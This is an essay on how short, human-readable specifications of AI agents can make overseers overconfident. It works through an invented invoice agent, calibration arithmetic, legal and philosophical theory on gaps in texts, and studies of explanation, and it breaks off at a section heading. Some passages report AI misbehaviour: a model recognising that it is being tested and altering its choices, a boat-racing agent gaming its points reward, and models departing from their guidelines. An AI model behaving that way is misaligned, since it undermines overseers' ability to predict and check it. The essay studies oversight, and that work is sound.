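# When short human-readable agent specifications give overseers false confidence

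## What an agent specification says, and what counts as false confidence

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings. A chatbot asked about an unpaid bill explains how to pay it, while an agent can open the mailbox, find the invoice, enter it in the accounts and schedule the payment. The agent's overseer is the person who has to approve, monitor or answer for that work. Overseers often start from a short specification, a text for human readers that states the agent's purpose, scope and limits.

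The most direct way to test whether short specifications make agents look more predictable than they are would be to randomly assign overseers a short specification, a long one or none, and then score their predictions of what the agent does. No such experiment seems to exist, so the evidence has to come from related work on how people understand explanations and documents, how they supervise agents, and how far real systems depart from their descriptions.

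People disagree about what counts as an agent. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) catalogued 30 widely used products, requiring four properties rather than offering a definition. A system had to work with little supervision, break a high-level goal into steps (in practice, make at least three tool calls by itself), have write access so that it could change things, and handle vague instructions across related tasks. They left out products built for a single domain, so an agent that only does bookkeeping would be excluded even if it had all four properties. They also borrow a scale of five roles for the human: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, and observer. One overseer can hold several of these roles in an afternoon, for example by approving a large payment and only observing small ones.

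### The texts that describe an agent

Much of the writing about agents is meant primarily for other machines to process. An agent card is a structured description of an agent's identity, skills and access, which its developer publishes so that others can find and call the agent. The best-known format belongs to Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that lets one agent delegate work to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes the card as a file at a fixed web address that lists the agent's name, its abilities, where to reach it and how to log in. The protocol treats the agent as opaque, so callers can't see its tools, memory, model or plan. The trimmed version in Google Cloud's *AgentCard* has five required fields (name, description, interfaces, version and skills) and no field for limits.

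A card can be very brief. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) gives the example of a weather agent whose single skill reads "Look up current weather conditions for cities", with a sample question about London. Red Hat treats a question about last winter's snowfall in Boston as out of scope, because the skill covers only current conditions. It uses near misses like this as test questions because agents overstep most often on them. It also says such cards are meant for discovery and routing, not enforcement.

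A tool description is one level down and presents a single tool to an agent. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that 20 of the 30 indexed agents support, it consists of a name, an input format and a text in ordinary language. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that the model picks its tools from this description without seeing the code, so a mismatch between description and code can mislead it.

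A plan comes from the agent itself. It covers one task and lists the steps the agent proposes, so the overseer can approve or change them before work starts.

The companies that build the underlying models write much longer behaviour guidelines, which set out how a model should act across all its uses. OpenAI wrote its guidelines, the Model Spec, mainly for people, whereas Anthropic wrote its own mainly for the model. A system card reports the tests a developer ran, usually before releasing a new model. Few agents have their own system card. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific cards for four of the 30 products they studied, and no public information in 135 of 240 fields on safety, so an overseer who wants to know more than the product page says will often find nothing.

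### What "never" can mean

Take an invented invoice agent with this specification:

> **Purpose:** reads supplier invoices and schedules payments.
> **Scope:** the accounts inbox; payments under 5,000 euros.
> **Limits:** never changes supplier bank details; asks for approval above the threshold.

Suppose the company receives an email from a regular supplier's address with a request to pay the attached invoice into a new bank account. An overseer who has read the specification will probably predict that the agent won't change the stored account number. The reliability of that prediction depends on what "never changes supplier bank details" means. The wording could describe what the developer meant the agent to do, what the software prevents it from doing, or what testers observed it to do.

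If the line reports an intention, the agent's instructions contain a sentence telling it to leave bank details alone. This is an instructed limit, one the agent is only told to respect. Real products can depend heavily on instructions. According to Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview*, the company's invoice-processing agent receives general instructions in natural language and works out each step from what it finds on the screen, with no fixed script. Model developers openly acknowledge the weakness of this kind of statement. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the guidelines as "not a claim that our models already behave this way perfectly today", and says they usually run up to three months ahead of actual behaviour. Training can lag behind the text, accidentally teach the wrong thing, miss rare situations, or produce behaviour that generalises in unintended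 ways. The preface to *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), gives a similar warning.

In OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) ran six models through 596 short test conversations and had an automated grader judge whether each answer complied with the Model Spec. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since they did not weight the prompts by importance or by how often such situations arise. The scores are good evidence that models don't always behave as their developer intends. But the prompts cover everyday text exchanges and no agentic work, so the scores don't show how often an invoice agent would touch a bank record.

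If the same line is a statement about prevention, it describes an enforced limit, which software or permissions impose whatever the agent tries to do. For example, the agent's account might have no right to edit that field. Anthropic's documentation for its programming agent, Claude Code, distinguishes the two kinds of limit. The surrounding software enforces permission rules, while written instructions shape what the model attempts but don't change what the software allows. Teaching slides from UT Austin describe an enforced boundary as holding "even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing".

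An enforced limit supports the firmest prediction of the three, but only about the exact action it blocks. Anthropic gives an example from its own product, where a rule that refuses commands beginning with "git push", which sends code to a shared repository, does not catch the same command with an option inserted in the middle. Similarly, a bookkeeping agent that cannot edit an existing supplier record might still create a new one with the fraudster's account number, and the specification would still be literally true. Microsoft guards against a similar problem by blocking any supplier record its agent creates until a person releases it, which leaves time for the usual phone call to the supplier's finance department.

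Some statements look like enforced limits but are not. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a tool's developer can attach labels to it, such as "read-only", but a tool with that label can still delete files. The Model Context Protocol blog (2026) says of these labels, "They aren't enforcement." The post distinguishes hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which bind, and recommends network controls or sandboxing (running the agent in a closed-off environment) for anything that needs a guarantee.

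The remaining possibility is that the line summarizes test results, in which case its value depends on the tests. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent handled 300 test invoices without altering a bank record. An agent that alters a bank record for one in every hundred invoices would still get through all 300 without doing so about 5% of the time, and at 200 invoices a week it would alter two records a week on average. If none of the test invoices came with an email about a new account, the results have little to do with the case that worries the overseer.

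Test conditions can differ from working conditions in other ways too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports agentic safety tests run without the additional safeguards used in production, so the deployed product may do better than these results. A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites a result from the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, readings of the model's internal states indicated that it took the situation for a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of the effect's size or direction.

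Product texts tend to mix all of this together. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* opens with a safety note that the agent "never performs severe or irreversible actions". Further down, the page describes an intended use (standard invoices from known suppliers), an enforced limit (the agent cannot exceed the permissions an administrator grants it) and a test record (hundreds of invoice scenarios, with no error rate given). More than one of these may be the basis for the "never". A careful reader can partly work out which from the rest of the page, but a reader who stops at the safety note cannot.

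### Measuring false confidence

False confidence is the amount by which an overseer's confidence in predicting an agent exceeds the accuracy of those predictions. To measure it, a researcher describes a number of situations, asks the overseer what the agent will do in each, and asks how likely each answer is to be right. Let $c_i$ be the stated probability for prediction $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the prediction comes true and 0 if it does not. Over $n$ predictions,

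$$\text{false confidence} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i ,$$

or mean stated confidence minus the share of correct predictions. A negative result means that the overseer is underconfident.

Suppose that before reading the invoice agent's specification, an overseer is 60% confident on average and right in 11 of 20 cases, or 55%. False confidence is then 5 percentage points. After reading it, the overseer is 90% confident and right in 13 of 20 cases, or 65%, so false confidence rises to 25 points. The specification improved the overseer's accuracy by 10 points but raised confidence by 30. A study that measures only accuracy, or only how well people feel they understand, therefore cannot show whether a specification gives false confidence.

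The Brier score, a standard measure for probability forecasts, is one way to judge whether this overseer is better or worse off. It averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. If the overseer states the same confidence in every case, the score rises from 0.25 before reading the specification to 0.29 after. By this measure the overseer forecasts worse after reading, despite being more accurate. Answering "50%" every time would score 0.25.

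Twenty cases are far too few for a real study. With accuracy around 60%, chance alone moves the share of correct answers by about 11 points either way, which is more than the improvement in the example. The choice of cases matters at least as much, because almost anyone would look accurate on twenty routine invoices.

An overseer can also score zero for false confidence and still be overconfident about some cases. Suppose an overseer is 90% confident about ten odd cases and right in five, then 50% confident about ten routine ones and right in nine. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so false confidence is zero. Yet the overseer is badly overconfident about the odd cases, where oversight is most needed. This is a failure of calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of predictions that come true. A researcher has to check calibration separately at each level of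 confidence and, ideally, for each type of case.

### Trust, reliance and true specifications

Confidence in a prediction differs from trust in the agent, since an overseer can be confident that an agent will mishandle foreign invoices. Trust is an attitude towards a system, and reliance is acting on its output or behaviour. They often occur together, but an overseer with 400 invoices to clear by Friday may rely on an agent without trusting it much, and one who trusts it completely may still phone the supplier because the auditors require it.

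False confidence does harm by leading overseers to rely on the specification. Suppose the overseer in the example opens an invoice by hand whenever they think the chance of a wrong prediction is above 20%. Before reading the specification, they put that chance at 40%, so they check all twenty invoices. Afterwards they put it at 10%, so they check none and miss the seven cases that turn out differently from the prediction. Software can rely on a description in much the same way without having any attitude towards it. The Model Context Protocol post describes skipping the confirmation dialog as the typical response to a read-only label. Skipping it is sensible only if the label is true, but according to the post, most client programs trust a tool's labels simply because someone installed the tool.

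An accurate specification can still produce false confidence. Suppose software prevents the invoice agent from ever changing supplier bank details. The overseer reads "never changes supplier bank details", assumes the agent is careful about fraud, and predicts that it will flag the email about the new account. The agent schedules the payment to the old account and flags nothing, so the prediction is wrong even though every line of the specification is true.

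Microsoft's pages on the Payables Agent could lead to this kind of mistake. The overview lists anomaly detection among the features the agent does not support, but the limitations section of the FAQ covers file formats, languages, volumes and accuracy, and does not mention anomaly detection. The omission doesn't make anything in the FAQ false, but an overseer who had read only the FAQ could easily expect the agent to notice an invoice for ten times the usual amount.

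An overseer can also sometimes predict an agent's behaviour rather well from a false specification. For example, an overseer who has watched the agent overwrite a bank record will discount the line stating that it never does. Comparing the specification with the software would reveal that false line, but it would not reveal the mistake in the case of the unflagged email, because there the overseer misinterpreted a true line.

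## Theory: why a short text leaves behaviour open and why readers fill the gap

### Counting what a text leaves open

Suppose that only ten yes/no features of an invoice matter: whether the supplier is known, whether there is a matching purchase order, whether the amount is under the threshold, and so on. Ten such features combine into $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ situations. Suppose also that the agent can do one of two things in each situation, pay or hold. A policy is a complete list of what the agent does in every situation, so there are $2^{1024}$ possible policies. A specification that settles 900 situations, which would be impressive for three lines, leaves 124 open. The number of policies that fit the text is then

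$$2^{1024-900} = 2^{124} \approx 2 \times 10^{37}.$$

Lengthening the text has limited effect, because each extra feature doubles the number of situations. The invoice agent's specification has about 200 characters. At eight bits per character, there are $2^{1600}$ possible texts of that length, so a suitable code could give each ten-feature policy its own text. With eleven features there are $2^{2048}$ policies, which is more than the number of possible texts. With twenty features, specifying an arbitrary policy takes about a million bits, or some 20,000 words. Most policies therefore have no short description.

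But nobody draws an agent at random from the list of policies, and a particular agent may have a short description. "Pays if and only if the invoice matches a purchase order" fixes the action in all 1,024 situations with eleven words, and a conventional payment script may work that way. An agent built on a language model probably doesn't, because its actions can depend on the wording of an email or the steps it has already taken, and may differ between two runs of the same case. This is a good reason to doubt that three lines capture the agent's behaviour, but it isn't a proof.

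The figure of $2^{124}$ also overstates the practical problem, because an overseer predicts one case at a time. If all the situations came up equally often, an overseer who knew the 900 settled answers and tossed a coin for the rest would be right 94% of the time. Accuracy is lower in real cases, since a fraudster will look for the situations that the text leaves open. Even so, an overseer who knows which situations are open can assign a 50% probability to each and stay calibrated. Gaps in the text limit accuracy, but they produce false confidence only when the overseer overlooks them or trusts guesses about them too much.

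### Where the words run out

It is often hard to tell which situations a text settles. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart notes that law has to work through general rules about classes of people, acts and things, so it depends on people recognising particular cases as members of a class. His best-known example is a rule against vehicles in a park. A car is clearly a vehicle, but it is much less clear whether an electric toy car is one. Hart called this feature of rules their open texture. He argued that it arises because rule-makers can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee.

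The invoice agent's specification allows payments under 5,000 euros and requires approval above that. Suppose a supplier's bill for 9,800 euros arrives as two invoices of 4,900. The agent can pay both without asking if "payment" means a single transfer, but it needs approval if "payment" means settling the whole bill. The company presumably set the threshold so that somebody would check before a large sum left the account, which favours asking. Yet plenty of suppliers charge half on order and half on delivery, and a company with hundreds of such jobs may not want to approve each one. The company may not have decided what it wants until somebody raises the question, so rereading the specification won't help. If the agent itself had split the bill to get under the threshold, most people would call that evasion, although the bank statement would look the same.

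The limit on bank details is clearly meant to keep fraudsters from redirecting a supplier's money, but the agent could still pay a fraudster through a newly created supplier record. Banning new records would be too broad, because the company does take on new suppliers. A supplier that has just merged with another firm might count as either new or old.

Enforcing a line of the specification in software removes its ambiguity, but only because a programmer has to choose a meaning. Software can block edits to an account field, but it can't block "anything that amounts to a change" until somebody defines what that covers. An overseer who reads only the English sentence doesn't see which definition the programmer chose.

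According to Bix (1991), in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, Hart considered open texture an advantage because it lets people interpret a rule reasonably in cases that the people who wrote it did not foresee. That is reasonable in law, where a judge can hear both sides before deciding. But an agent may choose a reading and act on it within seconds, and the overseer may learn which reading it chose only after it has, for example, sent a payment.

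Contracts have similar gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, collect the reasons that economists and legal scholars have given for them. A complete contract would cover every action in every possible state of the world. Drafters leave gaps because they don't think of everything, because a rare case costs more to write down than it is worth, or because no court could check whether the case had arisen. The parties may also leave a gap deliberately, so that they can settle the point later, when they know more, or let a judge decide it. One party may keep quiet about a problem to avoid revealing private information. For example, an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday looks complete, but it doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten.

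Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to reward functions, the numerical scores that designers use to train some agents, but most of the reasons also hold for texts written for overseers. The author of a short specification has limited foresight and time, and wants to be brief. The line "asks for approval above the threshold" leaves a point to be settled later. A vendor who writes the text and knows that the agent handles credit notes badly also has a motive to leave credit notes out. An important difference is that the farmer has read the order for peas, whereas the agent may run on separate instructions and never receive the text its overseer reads.

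### What Rice's theorem rules out

There is no fully general way to avoid relying on words by having a computer check an agent's program against each limit. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved this in 1951. His theorem covers any property of what programs do, as opposed to how their code looks, that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always answer correctly whether the program has it.

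The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program ever changes a bank record. Take any program P that has nothing to do with bank records, and write a new program that runs P to the end and then changes a bank record. The new program changes a record exactly when P finishes. We could therefore use the checker to find out whether P finishes, but Alan Turing had already proved that no algorithm can do this for every program.

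However, the theorem rules out only a single method that works for every program, and an overseer has just one program to check. It may be easy to prove that a program never changes a bank record if it contains no instruction that writes to the supplier database and no way to call one. Programmers can also use restricted languages that exclude whole classes of errors, supply proofs for a computer to check, or accept a checker that sometimes returns "don't know". An enforced limit avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on predicting what the program will do.

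Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a system with a fixed, finite memory, since in principle one could go through all its states. In practice, an agent built on a large language model has far too many states for that. It is also hard to define "suspicious invoice" precisely enough for a checker to use. Both obstacles are serious, but neither follows from Rice's theorem, so the theorem doesn't prove that agents are unverifiable.

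### How readers complete a list

Readers rarely treat the cases a text leaves out as coin tosses. The philosopher Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, explained how people get more from an utterance than its words mean. Grice proposed that people in conversation presume cooperation, which includes following a "maxim of quantity": give as much information as the purpose of the exchange requires. An implicature is something a speaker conveys in this way without saying it, and a hearer must be able to work it out by argument. For a list of limits, the argument would go like this:

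1. The specification lists two limits.
2. Its author knows the agent well, and knows that an overseer needs to hear about any important limit.
3. An author who left out another important limit would be giving less information than the overseer needs.
4. Nothing suggests that the author is being uncooperative, so there are no other important limits.

The conclusion is an example of unspecified information, which a reader may infer from a text that does not communicate it. Much depends on step 2, as two of Grice's examples show. In one, a teacher recommends a pupil for a philosophy job in a letter that praises only the pupil's English and attendance. The teacher must know how good the pupil is at philosophy and that the reader wants to hear about it, so the reader concludes that the pupil is no good at philosophy. In the other, somebody planning a holiday asks where a friend lives and is told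 "Somewhere in the South of France". The natural conclusion is that the person answering doesn't know the town.

An omission can therefore suggest that there is nothing to report, that the news is bad, or that the author doesn't know. Suppose the invoice agent's specification doesn't mention duplicate invoices. The agent may handle them well, it may pay them twice, or nobody may have tested it on them. An overseer who thinks of the author as a competent colleague will probably assume that the agent handles them well. With a new kind of product, it may be more likely that nobody has tested this.

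Grice points out that speakers can cancel an implicature, so an author could add "this list is not complete" to the specification. The overseer would then have no good reason to infer that the list is complete, but would still not know what is missing.

Philosophers disagree about how well Grice's account works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* objects that pure cooperation is often unrealistic. A defendant who is asked about a bank robbery and mentions going to hospital that day may be trying to mislead the jury without lying. A vendor's relationship with a customer is less adversarial than a trial but more so than a chat among friends. An in-house developer who writes a specification for the accounts department has less reason to hide anything, so the department can more safely presume cooperation.

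The encyclopedia also objects that the same reasoning supports inferences that nobody makes. From "some athletes smoke" people infer that not all do, supposedly because the speaker could have said "all athletes smoke", which is a stronger claim, and didn't. But "only some athletes smoke" is also a stronger claim, and the speaker didn't say that either, so the same reasoning would imply that all athletes smoke. The four steps above have this weakness too. They explain how an overseer could come to believe that a list of limits is complete, but only experiments can establish how many do.

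### Predicting an agent from its purpose

A line about purpose supports another kind of inference. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, one works from what it is made of and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as its designer intended, which is how people predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside it. From the intentional stance, one treats the system as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. One then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

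An overseer could read the true line about bank details and wrongly predict that the agent will flag the email about a new account, by supposing that the agent "wants" to protect the company's money and "knows" that such emails are a common fraud. Both assumptions would be reasonable about a human clerk, but neither is in the text. The overseer can make such a prediction without knowing how the agent works, which may feed the illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency of people to believe they understand a mechanism better than they can show when asked to explain it.

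Dennett thinks the strategy works on people almost all the time, and also on most mammals and on chess computers. In chess it cuts a long list of legal moves down to perhaps half a dozen plausible ones. It does worse with fine detail. Nobody can use it to predict a stock trader's exact purchases, though one may be very confident that the trader won't buy utilities today. Similarly, an overseer may correctly predict that the agent will try to get an invoice paid without knowing whether it will do so in one transfer or two. Many of the limits in a specification concern this kind of detail.

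The strategy also fails when the observer supplies the wrong goal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a system that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing video game by rewarding it for points. An observer who thought its goal was to win the race would have expected it to head for the finish line. Instead, it went in circles hitting targets that earned points, and never finished.

Overseers can also misjudge what an agent believes. Dennett's rule of thumb is to credit a system with all the relevant truths that its experience has made available. A clerk who has worked in the accounts office for a year has heard which suppliers are in trouble and who is on holiday. An agent that can read only the inbox won't know these things unless somebody put them in an email. An overseer who shares an office with the clerk can easily forget this.

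The intentional stance could still work well for many agents. For Dennett, whether it predicts a given system well is an objective fact about that system. An overseer can't learn this fact from the purpose line alone, because the line would read the same for an agent on which the stance fails.

### When silence should count as bad news

Economists have an argument for reading omissions much more suspiciously. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification: Theory and Practice*, trace it to 1981 papers by Grossman and by Milgrom. Suppose that five invoice agents catch 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10% of fraudulent invoices, and that each vendor knows its own figure and can prove it at no cost. If nobody publishes, customers assume the average, 50%, so the vendor of the best agent gains by publishing. Customers then assume 40% for the rest, so the vendor at 70% publishes too, and the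 assumed figure falls to 30%. The vendors at 50% and 30% follow for the same reason, and only the vendor at 10% stays silent. Economists call this unravelling. If a specification didn't mention fraud, an overseer who accepted this argument would conclude that the agent is bad at catching it.

Unravelling requires strong assumptions, however, and agent specifications violate several of them. One is that vendors know how good their own agents are. As *Certification Design with Common Values* recounts, Dye showed in 1985 that when some sellers are uninformed, sellers with bad news can hide among them. Suppose there are many vendors, spread evenly over the five levels above, and half of them have never tested their agents against fraud. The untested agents catch 50% on average. Among the vendors who did test, those at 10% and 30% now do best to keep quiet. They make up a fifth of all vendors,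 and their agents catch 20% on average. Across all the silent vendors, the average is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 50 + 0.2 \times 20}{0.7} \approx 41\%.$$

An overseer who expects 41% from a silent vendor's agent is right on average but far too optimistic about the worst agents. Silence is also very common in this market, as the index by Staufer and colleagues showed, so a missing line is only weak evidence that an agent is bad.

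Disclosure also has to be free, because when it is costly, only sellers above a certain level of quality disclose. In a three-line specification, one obstacle to disclosure is lack of space, so a missing line may just mean that the author ran out of room. Silence is also not always a bad sign. *Silence is Safest* (Bond and Zeng, 2018) cites research in which the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings, while fairly well-rated ones disclosed theirs to stand out from lower-rated restaurants.

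Customers also have to draw the right conclusion, and they may not. Dranove and Jin suggest that patients may go on believing that their own hospital is above average when it publishes no scores. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which many participants were likewise not suspicious enough of silence. Overseers have to notice an omission before they can be suspicious of it. The reader of Grice's testimonial letter knows that a reference for a philosophy job should mention philosophy, but someone overseeing an invoice agent for the first time may not know that a specification should mention anomaly detection.

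Requiring vendors to disclose more would make some omissions harder, but it could also lead vendors to test less. Dranove and Jin describe models in which sellers who must publish whatever they find investigate less. A drug company, for instance, might run fewer studies of side effects. The same incentive would apply to agent vendors if they had to publish every test result but could choose how many tests to run.

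### Why "plumber" works for people

Brevity alone can't be what makes a description misleading, because people predict one another from very short descriptions all the time. A householder who hears "The plumber is coming at nine" expects somebody who will turn off the water before cutting a pipe, leave the letters on the kitchen table unread and send a bill afterwards. Yet the word "plumber" leaves far more situations open than the invoice agent's specification does.

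The objection is partly right. The word "plumber" works because the householder already knows a great deal about plumbers, and the plumber knows what householders expect. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this shared background with an example. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes learns to carry them across an empty room. When a vase later appears in its path, the robot knocks it over. A human worker whose contract pays only for boxes walks around the vase, because people read such a contract as including unwritten terms. A worker who broke the vase might have to pay for it, lose the job or get a bad reputation, and would probably feel ashamed. The worker can also tell when the unwritten terms change, for example when the boxes hold medical equipment that injured people need at once and nobody would mind a broken vase.

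Much of what the word "plumber" seems to tell us about someone's behaviour therefore depends on shared training, norms and liability. Agents have some equivalents. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wrote in 2018 about systems that learn from a designed reward, but many current agents run on language models, which learn from huge amounts of human writing, including writing about how clerks and plumbers ought to behave. Their developers also train them towards published guidelines. Such an agent may well steer around the vase without a rule about vases, and to that extent people can predict its behaviour from a role description. But learning a norm does not guarantee following it reliably, and models still depart from their developers' guidelines in some tests.

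Sanctions are harder to reproduce, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that penalties such as damages or exclusion from future work don't transfer easily to machines. They suggest building a counterpart to guilt, in which the system counts an action as a loss if it predicts that a community would judge the action wrong. A company that sells or runs an agent can lose money and customers over a mistake, so its staff have a reason to design and test the agent carefully, but the agent itself has no licence or livelihood to lose when it decides whether to pay.

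Experience with the role also matters. Householders have dealt with plumbers for generations, and a plumber's habits change little from day to day. Invoice agents are new, and a vendor can replace the underlying model overnight without changing the description. An overseer's success at predicting the old version may then be weak evidence that they can predict the new one.

A role description such as "accounts clerk" therefore probably works best for ordinary tasks that agents and people do in similar ways. It is riskier where people follow a norm so reliably that nobody writes it down. An overseer who thinks of the agent as a clerk will expect it to phone the supplier before sending money to a new account. An experienced clerk wouldn't need to be told this, so the author of the agent's specification may not think to include it, or to check whether the agent can make phone calls.

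## Experiments on explanations: felt understanding against tested understanding

An overseer who has read that an agent "schedules payments" may feel able to say what it will do with a given invoice. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), the psychologists who named the illusion of explanatory depth, devised a way to test this kind of feeling. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that participants learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then used it to rate how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zips and can openers. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again.

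People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain something than they had before. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as capital cities, stories such as film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence can't fully explain it. Later researchers found the same overestimate in children and experts.

A drop in people's ratings of their own understanding is still only an indirect measure of what they know. Meyers (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, reports that explaining one phenomenon also exposes people's illusion that they understand unrelated ones. Someone who has just failed to explain how a zip works may feel less sure about everything else, so part of the drop could be a general loss of confidence. Researchers have to test people on a particular system to find out how much they know about it.

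### Labels and mechanisms

Rozenblit and Keil proposed four causes of the illusion, which Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) summarise in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* People rarely practise explaining complicated things. They overestimate how well they remember what they have seen. They also find it hard to tell when an explanation is complete, unlike the answer to a question about a capital city. Finally, they confuse labels with mechanisms. Someone who can name and describe the top-level parts of a complicated thing often assumes that they understand the whole, including the parts within those parts.

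This last cause matters most here because a short specification consists largely of top-level labels. "Reads supplier invoices and schedules payments" names two steps, and an overseer can repeat both correctly. The overseer may notice the gap in their understanding only when a colleague asks how the agent decides that two invoices are duplicates, or what it does with a scan it can't read.

*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* describes a related confusion between knowing how to use a device and knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. In English, "How does this work?" can refer to either. Someone who asks it while pairing a phone with a speaker wants instructions, and would be puzzled by an explanation of short-range radio waves. A reader could similarly mistake a line about an agent's purpose for an explanation of how it works.

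But an overseer doesn't always need to understand the mechanism, as Dennett's alarm clock example showed. False confidence concerns predictions of behaviour, so the experiments on zips can't settle the question about agents. That requires experiments in which people predict what a system will do.

### Predicting a loan model

Chromik and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind. Their participants played private lenders on an invented lending platform, where a model estimated how likely each applicant was to miss a payment. The model combined 100 decision trees and used seven features of the applicant. For each estimate, participants saw an explanation made of Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides the gap between the average prediction and the present one among the features:

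$$\text{predicted risk} = 32\% + \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_7 .$$

Here 32% is the average, and $\phi_i$ is what feature $i$ contributes for this applicant. For example, having three or more dependants lowered one applicant's predicted risk by 7 percentage points. The sum is exact, but it explains only one applicant's prediction. The same feature can count for far more or less for another applicant, because the model combines features in ways that a list of contributions doesn't show.

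Forty people took part by video call with a moderator, and 107 crowd workers took part alone. They explored a table of 16 applicants and could bring up new ones or invent their own. Then they wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model behaved, answered eight questions about what it would predict, and saw their scores. They rated their understanding after each stage. A rating of 1 meant being able to name the features the model used and what it predicted, 4 meant knowing how important the features were relative to one another, and 7 meant also knowing how particular values counted and interacted. The average ratings were:

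| Stage | With a moderator | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Before any explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing their own account | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their score | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Participants with a moderator answered 2.85 of the eight questions correctly on average, and crowd workers answered 2.66. Random guessing would have averaged 1.86. The test was rather strict, since six of the questions required choosing one of five risk bands and a near miss counted as wrong. People had learned something about the model, but not enough to predict it reliably.

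Writing an account lowered ratings significantly only in the moderated group, who spent about eleven minutes on it, compared with seven for the crowd workers. Answering the prediction questions didn't lower ratings significantly in either group. Most crowd workers revised their opinion only when they saw their scores. This is worrying for oversight because overseers don't get scores. If the agent does something an overseer wouldn't have predicted, the overseer finds out only by checking that case or hearing a complaint.

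Six participants thought aloud while they explored. One looked for rules that always apply. Others remembered a striking combination, such as self-employed people in rural areas being high risk, and missed that gender mattered too. Some called the model illogical when a feature didn't have the consistent effect they expected.

The experiment falls short of measuring false confidence in two ways. Participants rated their confidence on scales, and a rating of 4.75 can't be compared directly with a share of correct answers. Chromik and colleagues also never tested people's predictions before showing them explanations, so the explanations may have improved accuracy at least as much as confidence. The crowd workers rated themselves at 4.33 after five minutes with a table of predictions without explanations. Seeing explanations raised that rating by less than half a point, so much of the misplaced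 confidence came before the explanations.

### Reasons without content

An explanation can have the form of a reason and tell the reader nothing new. Researchers call such explanations placebic, an idea that goes back to an experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978). As Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) recount in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, people complied with a request much more often when it came with a reason, and a nonsensical reason worked nearly as well as a meaningful one. But when complying had greater consequences, people paid attention to the content and the meaningful reason worked better.

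In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and Krémer tested explanations in a program that recommends food. Participants got no explanation, a placebic one or a real one, and the placebic explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. But the three groups had only 30 people in total, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

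Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, also tested what their 189 participants had learned. Participants chose the age at which an American should start drawing a Social Security pension, a subject few of them knew much about. They all practised on ten cases and saw the best answer after each. One group saw only those answers. A second group also got placebic messages, for instance that filing at 70 brings this person the most benefits in the long run. A third got what Shymanski and colleagues call actionable explanations, for instance that the person has a long lifespan and should therefore file late to get higher monthly payments. All three groups then took a test of ten new cases without help.

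On the test, the actionable group missed the best age by 2.5 years on average, the group without explanations by 2.9 and the placebic group by 3.1. The actionable group did significantly better than the placebic group. Its lead over the group without explanations was clear in the bonus payments participants earned, but not in the average error. Yet the placebic group was as satisfied with the AI assistant as the actionable group.

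This result supports only a limited conclusion. The satisfaction questions included whether people had enjoyed the assistant, and people can enjoy an assistant without feeling able to predict anything. Placebic messages also didn't make people more satisfied with the practice session than no messages did. And participants had some idea of how well they were doing, since those who made smaller errors on the test tended to rate the practice session and the explanations more highly.

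The finding is still a reason to be wary of judging specifications by asking readers whether they like them. If overseers are like these participants, a satisfaction survey may not distinguish a placebic line, such as "processes each invoice according to its details to ensure correct payment", from one that lets them predict the agent's behavior, such as "holds any invoice without a purchase order".

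### Explanations that obscured a fault

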